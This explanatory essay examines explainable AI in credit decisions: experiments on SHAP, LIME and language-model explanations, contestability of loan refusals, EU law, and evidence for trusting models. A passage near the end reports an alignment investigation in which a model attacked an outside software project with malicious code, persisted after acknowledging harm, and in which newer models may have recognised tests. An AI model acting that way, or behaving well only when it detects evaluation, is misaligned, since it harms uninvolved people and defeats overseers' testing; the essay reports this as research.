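| Values typical of similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values from counterfactuals | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with a particular model output | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the accuracy figures differs reliably from 1. They are imprecise because the 3,735 reviews were split across nine conditions, an average of about 415 each. Judging by its standard error, even the highest figure, 1.19, is compatible with anything from a modest loss to a substantial gain. The experiment therefore can't rule out that some version helps, but a bank could not count on any of them to improve its decisions. The explanations did not save time either, since the typical review took between 0% and 16% longer with them.

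Confidence did rise with some versions. For three of them, the odds of a higher confidence rating were about 1.5 times the odds without an explanation (odds ratios of 1.49 to 1.58). If a reviewer would otherwise feel strongly confident about half her decisions, an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise that to 60%. The odds ratio of 1.30 is borderline, and the other four could easily be due to chance. The claim in the paper's abstract that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is stronger than these results support. Inexperience with the technology is unlikely to fully explain the rise, because 18 of the 37 participants rated their knowledge of machine learning as high.

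The choice of background therefore affects users as well as the SHAP values. The conditional version raised users' confidence the most but did not change their accuracy. A bank that chose its background by asking officers which explanations made them most confident might well choose the conditional version.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested whether standard scores for explanations, including the deletion and insertion tests of faithfulness, predict how people respond to the explanations. None of the scores was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Filling in zeros gave the best deletion score but the most confusing explanations. Using cases with a particular model output gave the best insertion score but the second most confusing explanations. Explanations that concentrated on a few features, which designers often assume are easier to use, were associated with lower confidence.

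The researchers did not check the scores against accuracy, but no version reliably improved accuracy, so there was little for the scores to predict. A good deletion score may still be some evidence that an explanation is true of the model, but it can't replace testing whether people decide better with the explanation than without it.

An earlier experiment had similar results with professionals doing their usual work. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes how fraud analysts reviewed real online purchases with either a model's score alone or the score and an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP and a method for tree-based models, and none of the three improved the analysts' decisions.

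These two experiments are fairly typical. Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found that people did better with explained recommendations than with no AI, but that the explanations themselves added only a small gain. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true effect may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference across studies.

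### Explanations written by language models

Many people now encounter explanations mainly as fluent prose that a language model writes to justify its answer. LIME and SHAP query the model, but a language model explaining its answer only writes more text, which doesn't test what the answer depended on. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) calls such texts "exoplanations" and considers showing them to users who expect real explanations deceptive design. Most of these texts are arguments that the answer is right, so experiments with them mainly test how people respond to arguments.

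Such arguments can be very useful. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a paper first titled "The Persuasion Paradox", gave 80 students ten questions each from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the ten correctly. Each student saw its answers in one of four forms:

| What students saw | Followed correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
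|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and stated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations helped students accept its correct answers and correct its wrong ones. Students who read the explanations were the only group to do better than the model, which was 60% accurate, although they still missed more than half of its errors. Each group had only 20 students, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but these students were more accurate than every other group by a statistically significant margin.

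The same approach did not work on visual puzzles, in which people had to find the missing part of a pattern. Written explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the AI's answer alone. People who read them corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, against 37.5% for people who saw stated probabilities for each possible answer. However, the variation in correction rates across the study's groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). These two groups also saw answers from different AI models, so the explanations may not be the reason for the difference.

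Cohen and colleagues used the same kind of puzzle to separate the effect of the AI's answer from that of the explanation. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle on their own, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heat map.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
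| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only when they also saw the explanation. The explanation did not improve their accuracy further. The rise in confidence was small, but it resembles the result for some of the SHAP versions in the risk and fraud reviews.

#### False trust

People may be most vulnerable to a persuasive text when they can't work out the answer themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw an argument for it, arguments for and against it, the model's reasoning trace (the text it produced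 before answering), or a summary of the trace.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

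Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. One-sided arguments did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and people accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw both sides. But the gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers was about as large with the full trace as with both sides, and it was smallest with no explanation.

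The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% without an explanation, 43.9% with one-sided arguments and 40.9% with arguments on both sides. Each group had 25 people and made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% is about four judgements. The experiment supports showing both sides more strongly than it supports the claim that showing only one side is harmful.

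It also shows that people's own ratings can be a poor guide to whether an explanation helps them. They rated the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind of explanation, and the reasoning traces only 56.5% of the time. A different language model had written the one-sided arguments after the answers existed, so they could hardly have described how the answers arose. People judged 55.8% of the answers correctly when they found a reasoning trace helpful, and 66.7% when they didn't.

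Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, ran a larger experiment on predictions more like those a bank makes. They asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and most also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations did not change people's accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, but they slowed people down.

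The written explanations did no better than charts of important features in this respect. Marusich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which likewise found that such charts had little benefit over predictions alone. They also cite an exception, an experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues in which explanations helped people decide which mushrooms to pick.

### Reasons people trust an explanation

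The content of an explanation can greatly affect how much people trust a model. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) asked law students familiar with bail decisions whether they would trust a model enough to deploy it. The model was the same in every case, but the share who said yes ranged from 10% to 88% depending on which explanation they saw.

Han and Ektefaie found that experts trust explanations that agree with their own knowledge. They showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students heat maps for imaginary image classifiers. Each heat map came with a score for how faithfully it described the classifier, and participants rated whether they would recommend the classifier on a scale from −2 to 2. For chest X-rays, doctors gave ratings 1.8 points higher when a faithful heat map highlighted the medically relevant area than when it highlighted another. When the score showed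 that the heat map was very unfaithful, highlighting the relevant area still raised their ratings by 1.1 points. One doctor said the heat map was more important than "any F value stats".

Laypeople showed this effect too. Students who had just learned to tell male from female monarch butterflies gave much higher ratings to classifiers whose heat maps highlighted the right parts of the wing. The evidence that laypeople base their ratings on faithfulness is weaker, since only one of the four relevant comparisons was statistically significant. Explanations in everyday use also seldom come with a faithfulness score.

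Explanations with very little content can sometimes be convincing. A small study by Eiband and colleagues found similar trust in real and "placebic" explanations. The idea came from psychology, where Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had studied the effect of placebic information on dealings between people in 1978. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that false explanations can be even more convincing than honest ones.

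But explanations don't always increase trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, neither random nor faithful explanations made people trust a classifier that was right only 3% of the time, presumably because people could see its mistakes. Explanations also lowered trust in the best classifier in that study. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) found that full explanations lowered trust in a trustworthy program that acts on explicit beliefs and goals, and suggests that the explanations may have been too long or too complex. Explanations of why the program did one thing instead of another produced more trust than the full ones.

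An explanation can raise or lower trust depending on how sensible or readable it seems, as well as on how good the model is. Users who can check the model's output against something they already know have some protection against misplaced trust. The experiments in which explanations improved decisions suggest that being able to check the output matters more than the explanation's format.

### When explanations help

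Explanations seem to help most when the reader can check their content against the case. In the experiment on meals, the AI once misidentified churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Anyone who looked at its photographs of supposedly similar meals could see the mistake. A student answering an LSAT question can likewise compare each step of a written argument with the passage. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this may be easier than applying a verbal explanation to a visual puzzle. But being able to check an argument isn't enough, since the human experts' explanations of the same LSAT answers helped much less.

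Chen and Talwalkar wanted to help conference organisers match papers with reviewers. As a stand-in, they asked people to match a summary with the right article, which required checking information about the documents rather than the model. Participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods made worse decisions than those who saw none, though most thought the highlights helped. In one example, SHAP's highlights left out the words "river levels rising", the detail that set the right article apart from the others. The researchers then designed highlights that showed people where to look by marking similar passages in the two documents. These highlights improved decisions, although they explained nothing about the model.

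Sources can have the same use. According to Palod and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that a language model's explanations made people rely more on both its right and its wrong answers. People relied less on the wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanations contained inconsistencies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that people who used an AI's explanations tended to rely on it more, by their own account, and people who used the underlying evidence tended to rely on it less. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". This participant's distrust came first, so the correlation doesn't prove that seeing evidence makes people more careful.

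People also need some knowledge of the subject to check an explanation. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites earlier work in which every kind of explanation was more or less useless to people who knew little about the subject. An expert who can easily work out the answer hardly needs an explanation. Explanations probably most help people in between, who couldn't easily find the answer but could recognise a bad reason for it. The entrance exam results loosely fit this pattern. People who thought they might solve a problem given more time judged 64.0% of answers correctly with arguments on both sides and 47.4% with no explanation, whereas people who already knew the solution did best with no explanation.

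A SHAP chart can show a loan officer which entries to check first. Suppose it attributes most of a high score to an income of £160,000, but the payslip in the file shows £16,000. She can see that the recommendation depends on a typing error and overrule it without checking every other entry. But if all the entries are correct and the score is still wrong, she has nothing to compare the chart with. She can confirm that the applicant's income is high, but not that it should add 0.15 to their score.

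All this assumes that officers check the explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people tend to believe a long, plausible explanation without examining whether it is accurate or logical, and proposes showing explanations only when a user's trust is low. In experiments by Green and Chen, cited by Buçinca and colleagues, people did best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the model's recommendation. A bank could ask its officers to do the same. It would lose some of the time the model was meant to save, but an officer who has already reached a view has a reason to read the explanation when the model's recommendation differs from hers.

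## Explanations for people who want to contest a decision

A loan officer can compare an explanation with the applicant's file and overrule the model. The applicant gets only a letter with the decision and perhaps a reason for it. If the bank refuses her, she can seek recourse, which means accepting the refusal and finding out what to change so that a later application succeeds. Alternatively, she can contest the refusal by showing that it was wrong.

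Counterfactual explanations suit a rejected loan applicant who is willing to change her circumstances, because "you would have got the loan with less debt" is advice she can act on. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that explanations mostly don't help her contest the refusal, though researchers have often assumed they do. Paying off a debt changes her ability to repay as well as the bank's decision, but if she contests the refusal, she believes she would have repaid the loan without any such change, so she needs evidence about the decision the bank has already made.

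### What counts as a wrong decision

Freiesleben and his co-authors judge the bank by its own standards. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know who will, so it lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above a threshold, say 80%. It doesn't know that chance either, so it relies on the model's estimate from the data in its files.

A refusal can therefore be wrong in two senses. It is normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. It is epistemically incorrect if her true features give her more than an 80% chance of repaying. For example, if her chance is 90% but the model estimates 70%, the refusal is epistemically incorrect even if she would later have lost her job and defaulted.

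This approach is useful in practice because most disputes never reach a court, so the applicant has to persuade the bank itself. The bank can easily reject a demand to take bigger risks, but it is harder for it to reject evidence that it misjudged a risk by its own standard.

### When an explanation clashes with common sense

The usual argument for explanations comes from the legal scholars Selbst and Barocas. People know many rules of thumb about lending, for example that asking for a bigger loan shouldn't improve an applicant's chances. If an explanation shows that the model violates such a rule, the applicant seems to have found an error.

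In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a decision tree trained on German credit data rejected an applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight for this applicant.

Such a clash shows an error somewhere near the applicant's case, but the error may not be the applicant's own refusal. Suppose a man has a low income, high debt and no favoured postcode, and the bank's model f refuses him with a score of 0.2. His closest counterfactual is the same application with a favoured postcode, which the model scores at 0.5 and approves. He objects that two people who differ only in their address should get the same decision. If he is right, exactly one of the two decisions is wrong. But if only people with both a high income and low debt repay, the wrong decision is the approval, so the bank should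 fix the model and still refuse him.

A conflict between a LIME explanation and the facts can show even less. In one of the paper's counterexamples, people's true chance of repaying rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a feature increases from 0 to 1, but the model's estimate peaks when the feature is 0.5 and then falls. For a person whose feature value is 0.6, LIME correctly shows that increasing the feature lowers the model's estimate, although the true chance rises. The model estimates this person's chance at 0.8, and the true chance is 0.6. Both are above the approval threshold of 0.5, so the approval is correct, as are the decisions about everyone with similar feature values.

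Anchors can also conflict with rules that state sufficient grounds for a decision. A second tree refused everyone with a low checking-account status and a loan of more than 31 months. The researchers compared this with a rule that people with loans that long should be approved if they have enough savings. Ten people in the training data met the conditions of both rules. An applicant who meets the conditions of the approval rule and can show that the rule is sound has good grounds for reversal. But those grounds come from the approval rule, and the anchor only confirms that the model doesn't follow it.

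Freiesleben and colleagues arrange all this into four levels, with the strongest grounds for reversal at the top:

| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank misjudged whether she would repay | Overlooked facts about her |
| Epistemic contestability | The bank misjudged her chance of repaying, given her features | Wrong data about her, or equally good models that disagree |
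| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about someone similar | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone similar | A LIME weight that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

Even the lower levels require the rule of thumb to be right, and it often isn't. A lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign a contract. A very high income can go with irregular self-employment and a lower chance of repayment.

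A clash can still be a good reason to ask for a review. The tree that favored the bigger loan classified only 68% of test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for about 70%, and it rejected about a quarter of the good applicants. The applicant was right to suspect it. But most models make some errors, so a bank can admit to an error in its model and still reasonably maintain that this refusal was correct.

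An important exception is that sometimes a decision is wrong because of the reason behind it, as when a lender relies on race. Freiesleben and colleagues mention this exception but leave it aside. In an example by Wachter and colleagues, the counterfactuals for two law students changed their race from Black to white. Those counterfactuals would be direct evidence in a discrimination complaint, no matter how accurate the predicted grades were.

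### Evidence that does support reversal

Wrong data about the person is the simplest of the three kinds of evidence. Suppose the bank's records show that a woman has a high income, high debt and no favoured postcode. Her score is 0.2, and the bank refuses her. But she paid off the debt last year, and with the correct entry her score would be 0.6. If she can prove that she paid, the bank can't uphold the refusal without doubting its own model.

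To find the mistake, she needs to see the data the bank used. She also needs what Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access, which lets a person submit a limited number of altered inputs and see the results. An explanation might give her some of this information. "You would have been approved with low debt" reveals that the bank thinks her debt is high. But this application has two equally close counterfactuals, because a favoured postcode would also raise her score to 0.5, which is above the threshold. If the bank's letter mentions only the postcode, she learns nothing about the error in her file.

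The argument depends on the model treating the corrected data properly. If the bank had recorded the wrong postcode for the man with a low income and high debt, correcting it would get him a loan that he wouldn't repay. His appeal would succeed under the bank's own rules, and the bad loan would be the result of a flaw in the model.

The second kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, which means that models that perform about equally well disagree about a person. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as a random seed, so the bank could have ended up with any of many such models. Suppose it trains 20 of them, and 12 refuse an applicant while 8 approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 8 of the 20 models, or 40%, are wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that if a person's data are correct, the chance that a randomly drawn model misjudges that person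 is at least the share of models that refuse or the share that approve, whichever is smaller.

This seems to me weaker grounds for reversal than the paper suggests.

The applicant can show that the bank's answer depended heavily on chance, which is a strong reason for a person to look at her case again. But the bound describes the bank's process, so it doesn't show that she was wrongly refused. Her refusal could be right no matter how many other models would have approved her.

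The third kind is overlooked facts. A model uses a fixed set of features, while a human decision-maker can consider anything relevant. A student accused of cheating can show the professor drafts, handwritten notes or a version history, and a loan applicant might show the bank a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. In practice the bank has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to argue that it changes her chances enough to change the decision, and negotiate with the bank.

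All of this would burden the bank, which would have to train extra models, reveal some of how its model behaves, and read what applicants send in. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a lender can't support a real challenge to a decision, perhaps it shouldn't automate that decision.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

Their account works best when the bank wants to correct its mistakes. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, start from the case where it does not. Developers debugging a model want the most revealing explanation they can get, as does a company building a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it. But a bank that has refused someone a loan knows that she may use the explanation against it, so it has a reason to prefer one that won't help her contest the refusal.

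The bank can choose among several explanations, because different methods and settings give different explanations of the same prediction. For the woman with the outdated debt record, it could report the counterfactual about debt or the one about postcode. A bank that would rather not discuss postcodes would send the first. Both are true, so checking the letter for accuracy would not reveal that the bank had left one out. Providers can also manipulate explanations to make a model look harmless.

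Bordt and colleagues doubt that outside examiners can solve this. An examiner with little access can at best check that the explanation is consistent with the decision, and one with enough access to check more could test the model's decisions directly, without the explanation. They conclude that such explanations are pointless or even harmful where interests conflict, and that a society unwilling to give lenders this discretion has to forbid black boxes.

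That conclusion is probably too strong for lending. Banks lose money when they turn away people who would repay, so their interests only partly conflict with the applicant's. A regulator could also fix the method and its settings in advance. If the regulator required banks to report every equally close counterfactual, the woman would learn about both the debt and the postcode. The bank would still define the features, but it would have less freedom than it has now.

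### What European law requires

The leading ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was nevertheless good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

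The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court found in 2019 that CK had not received it, but there was no agreement on what the company had to disclose. An expert appointed by a second court wanted it to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges within which values stayed the same. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

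The Court of Justice ruled differently. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that the company must set out "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for a customer like CK to see what it did with her data. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the competing interests.

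These GDPR duties are in force, along with the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. They cover decisions based solely on automated processing. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* explains that, under an earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, such decisions include a credit score on which another company "draws strongly".

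Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also covers decisions in which a human takes part. People can demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" if a high-risk system contributed to a decision that seriously affects them. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use.

Loan applicants probably cannot use this right yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed parts of the Act but not Article 86. Under the same regulation, however, the rules that classify these systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. The regulation also exempts most systems already in use by then, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs a model now and does not significantly change its design might therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article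 86.

The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit lets consumers ask for human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their own view, and a review of the decision. Member states must apply the new national rules from 20 November 2026.

### Whether the methods meet the court's test

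According to the Court's press release, an explanation must enable a person "to understand and challenge the automated decision". Counterfactuals help with understanding fairly well, because they show how different data would have changed the result, as the Court suggested, and are true of the model the lender used. However, the theorem on informative explanations implies that a counterfactual may reveal nothing about other inputs unless it comes with a range in which it holds.

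LIME and SHAP are less useful for contesting a decision. LIME's weighted sum only approximates the model the lender used, and the approximation may be poor. SHAP values depend on background data that the lender chose, and a customer could easily misunderstand a value such as "postcode: −0.15".

Whether a person can challenge the decision depends on what went wrong. If a letter listed the woman's recorded data and said that low debt would have led to approval, she would have what she needed to win. The same letter would help an applicant with correct data understand the refusal, but would give them no argument against it. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that a Polish legal scholar calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". That is close to the truth when the model is at fault, but too harsh if the lender has its facts wrong.

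Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some right to the missing evidence. The right to express a point of view would let applicants submit overlooked facts, and a broad reading of the right to an explanation could include what-if access. Their case for disclosing disagreement between models is weaker. It relies partly on a recital, which guides how courts read a law but doesn't create duties by itself. Such disclosure would also oblige lenders to train models they never intend to use.

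### Explanations that discourage appeals

An explanation can also affect whether people try to challenge a decision at all. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and some got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the average answers on seven-point scales:

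| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The release presents this as good news for courts, and it may partly be. Feeling respected accounted for most of the link between explanations and trust, and people who lose a case have a reasonable claim to respect whether or not it helps them win an appeal.

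But respect is not evidence that a ruling is correct. The experiment varied what the court explained but not the quality of the ruling, so it gives no reason to think that explanations discourage only appeals against sound rulings. If they discourage appeals against wrong rulings just as much, more mistakes will stand. A general description of how the AI works, which contains nothing about the person's own case, lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the recommendation itself.

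These findings come from imagined rulings and stated intentions, and there is little evidence from real cases to compare them with. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how people in the UK justice system were affected when AI helped handle their cases. A court could test whether its explanations help people by giving participants a mix of sound and faulty rulings, each with its explanation, and counting the appeals against each kind.

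## What evidence can establish that a model deserves trust

Evaluating a model means testing a stated claim about it with a procedure the model could fail. The claim has to name a task, a population and a tolerated error. For example, a bank might claim that its loan model approves fewer than one in 1,000 applicants on postcode alone. Nobody can test the claim that a model is "trustworthy" until someone says what result would refute it.

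In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) bases a theory of trust on claims like this and, following Jacovi and Miller, calls them contracts. A contract consists of a data distribution, a set of tasks, and a rule that turns the model's results into a pass or a fail. Shen suggests grading any evidence about a contract on whether the conclusion follows from it, how relevant it is to the contract, and how easily people can understand it. The approved applicant's anchor, "high income and low debt", would get a high grade for ease of understanding but a low one for relevance, because it covers only people with strong grounds for approval besides their postcode.

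### What a clean test is worth

Suppose the bank draws 3,000 applications at random and finds that the model approved none of them on postcode alone. If the true rate of such approvals were 0.1%, the probability of a clean run would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

and at any higher rate it would be lower still. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. One bad approval among the 3,000 would have raised this bound to about 0.16%.

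The 95% means that the procedure would wrongly clear a model with a rate of 0.1% or more at most one time in 20. It isn't the probability that this particular model's rate is below 0.1%. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) lists a similar misreading of confidence intervals among the common errors in applied statistics.

To get a probability, the bank has to add an assumption about the models on offer. In the earlier calculation with invented rates, a reassuring explanation raised the probability that a model was sound from 0.70 to 0.74. Suppose that sound models never approve anyone on postcode alone, and that faulty ones do so for at least one applicant in 1,000. A clean run of 3,000 then raises the probability to at least

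0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.05) ≈ 0.98

A reassuring explanation doesn't provide this kind of bound. An anchor's precision measures only how often the model gives the same prediction for inputs that meet the anchor's conditions, so even a model that is always wrong could have anchors with perfect precision.

The bound holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the test sample. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 has a low income, high debt and a favoured postcode. The faulty model f approves all of them, but 74% of random samples of 3,000 would contain no such person, so the bank would usually see nothing wrong. The bank would still be right that the rate was below 0.1%. If it then advertised in the favoured area and these applicants became one in 100, the rate would be ten times the bound, and the bank could not detect this from the old test.

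### Testing behaviour

Shen argues that being able to run a black box freely is both necessary and sufficient for judging whether to trust it, and that interpretability is neither. It is sufficient because a contract concerns only what the model does with its inputs, and a person who can run the model on any data and any task can check any contract. Seeing inside the model may save effort, but it isn't needed. Shen points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

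Shen uses software to argue that trusting a model requires running it. Programmers may trust a short program after reading it, but they also test long ones, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth warned readers of some code, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". For some programs, nobody can answer certain questions about their behaviour without running them. Shen concedes that this part of the argument applies only to complicated models. A manager who has the formula for f, for example, can see the postcode fault without running the model.

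The claim of sufficiency has a bigger gap, because a tester who is allowed to run any test still has to know which tests to run and may not have the data for them. Free access to the X-ray networks, for example, would have exposed their fault only if someone had collected data from a second hospital.

Another difficulty with language models is that some produce text saying that they may be in a test. In July 2026, during a security exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by people uninvolved in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5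 never did.

The institute's researchers say they cannot confidently credit the newer Anthropic models' lower attack rates to better alignment, since these models may have recognised the test. The newer models raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs.

A clean score can also mislead if a model holds back only because an attack is difficult. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also never attempted delivery, but its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of its task, so it might well attack more often where attacking is easier. That reasoning, itself a kind of explanation, gave a reason to doubt a good result. But Järviniemi and colleagues warn that they have no clear way to verify it, and what a model says when questioned can differ sharply from what it does. They edited Mythos 5's notes, adding as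 many as 16 pieces of evidence that its target was a real person outside the exercise. With enough of this evidence, the model usually answered that an attack would do harm, but it kept attacking in every run.

It is still unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Test results can be wrong in either direction, since *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that nothing in a simulation has consequences. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting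 Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

An ordinary loan model is much easier to test than a language model, which may detect the difference between a test and real use. The loan model receives only the application, so a realistic invented application gets the same score as a real one with the same entries. Shen's claim of sufficiency is therefore nearly right for the bank, as long as it knows which applications to try, but much less safe for a language model.

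### Track records and trials

Evidence from real use avoids the problem of artificial tests. The philosophical basis for relying on such evidence is reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a version of this view for medical AI, arguing that a doctor can be justified in accepting a black box's diagnosis if there is good evidence that the black box is reliable.

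Doctors already rely on clinical testing to justify prescribing drugs whose mechanisms are not fully understood. Alex John London compared models to such drugs in 2019, and Afroogh and colleagues give the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have prescribed safely for decades.

A randomised trial is stronger evidence than a record because it includes a comparison. A bank could randomly assign applications to officers who have the model and officers who don't, then compare the unpaid loans two years later. The trial would also measure how people respond to the model, which no test of the model alone can do. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

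A good record is a reliable guide only to performance under similar conditions. Shen mentions Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, whose pilots kept relying on the autopilot after an altimeter had failed. An autopilot's record with working instruments is a poor guide to how it will behave with a broken one. The comparison with drugs also has a weakness, because a supplier can change a model overnight, whereas acetaminophen remains the same molecule.

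A bank's lending records can reveal bad loans but not mistaken refusals, because the bank sees repayments only from people it approved. A model could turn away thousands of applicants who would have repaid, and none of those errors would appear in the records. To estimate how often this happens, the bank would have to lend to a small random share of the people the model refuses and accept some losses. Few banks would like this, but without it they can't claim to know how accurate their refusals are.

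### Models that people can read

Rudin would have the bank use an inherently interpretable model, and her best evidence, such as the three-rule list that matched COMPAS, comes from tabular data like the bank's. The main advantage of such a model is that reading it reveals how it treats every possible input. A random sample would probably miss the rare applicant whose only strength is a favoured postcode, but a reader can find that case in the formula as easily as any other.

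Reading a model can show how it makes predictions, but not whether they are fair or accurate. In an example from Bordt and colleagues, a doctor inspects the curves of a generalized additive model, one per feature, to see whether it rates patients with pneumonia as high-risk, or how a prediction would change with a different input. Finding out whether the model would discriminate against a historically disadvantaged group in use takes separate fairness measurements. A bank also can't learn from a formula who will repay, so Rudin's readable models need testing against outcomes just as black boxes do.

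Readability can also make people less careful. Shen cites an experiment in which people gave a transparent model more authority than a black box, even when the transparent model performed worse, and were less able to correct its mistakes. Shen also argues that a black box deserves more trust than a readable model if it clearly does better on the contract that matters. Rudin would reply that black boxes seldom do better on tabular data. A bank can find out whether one does on its own data by training both kinds of model and comparing them.

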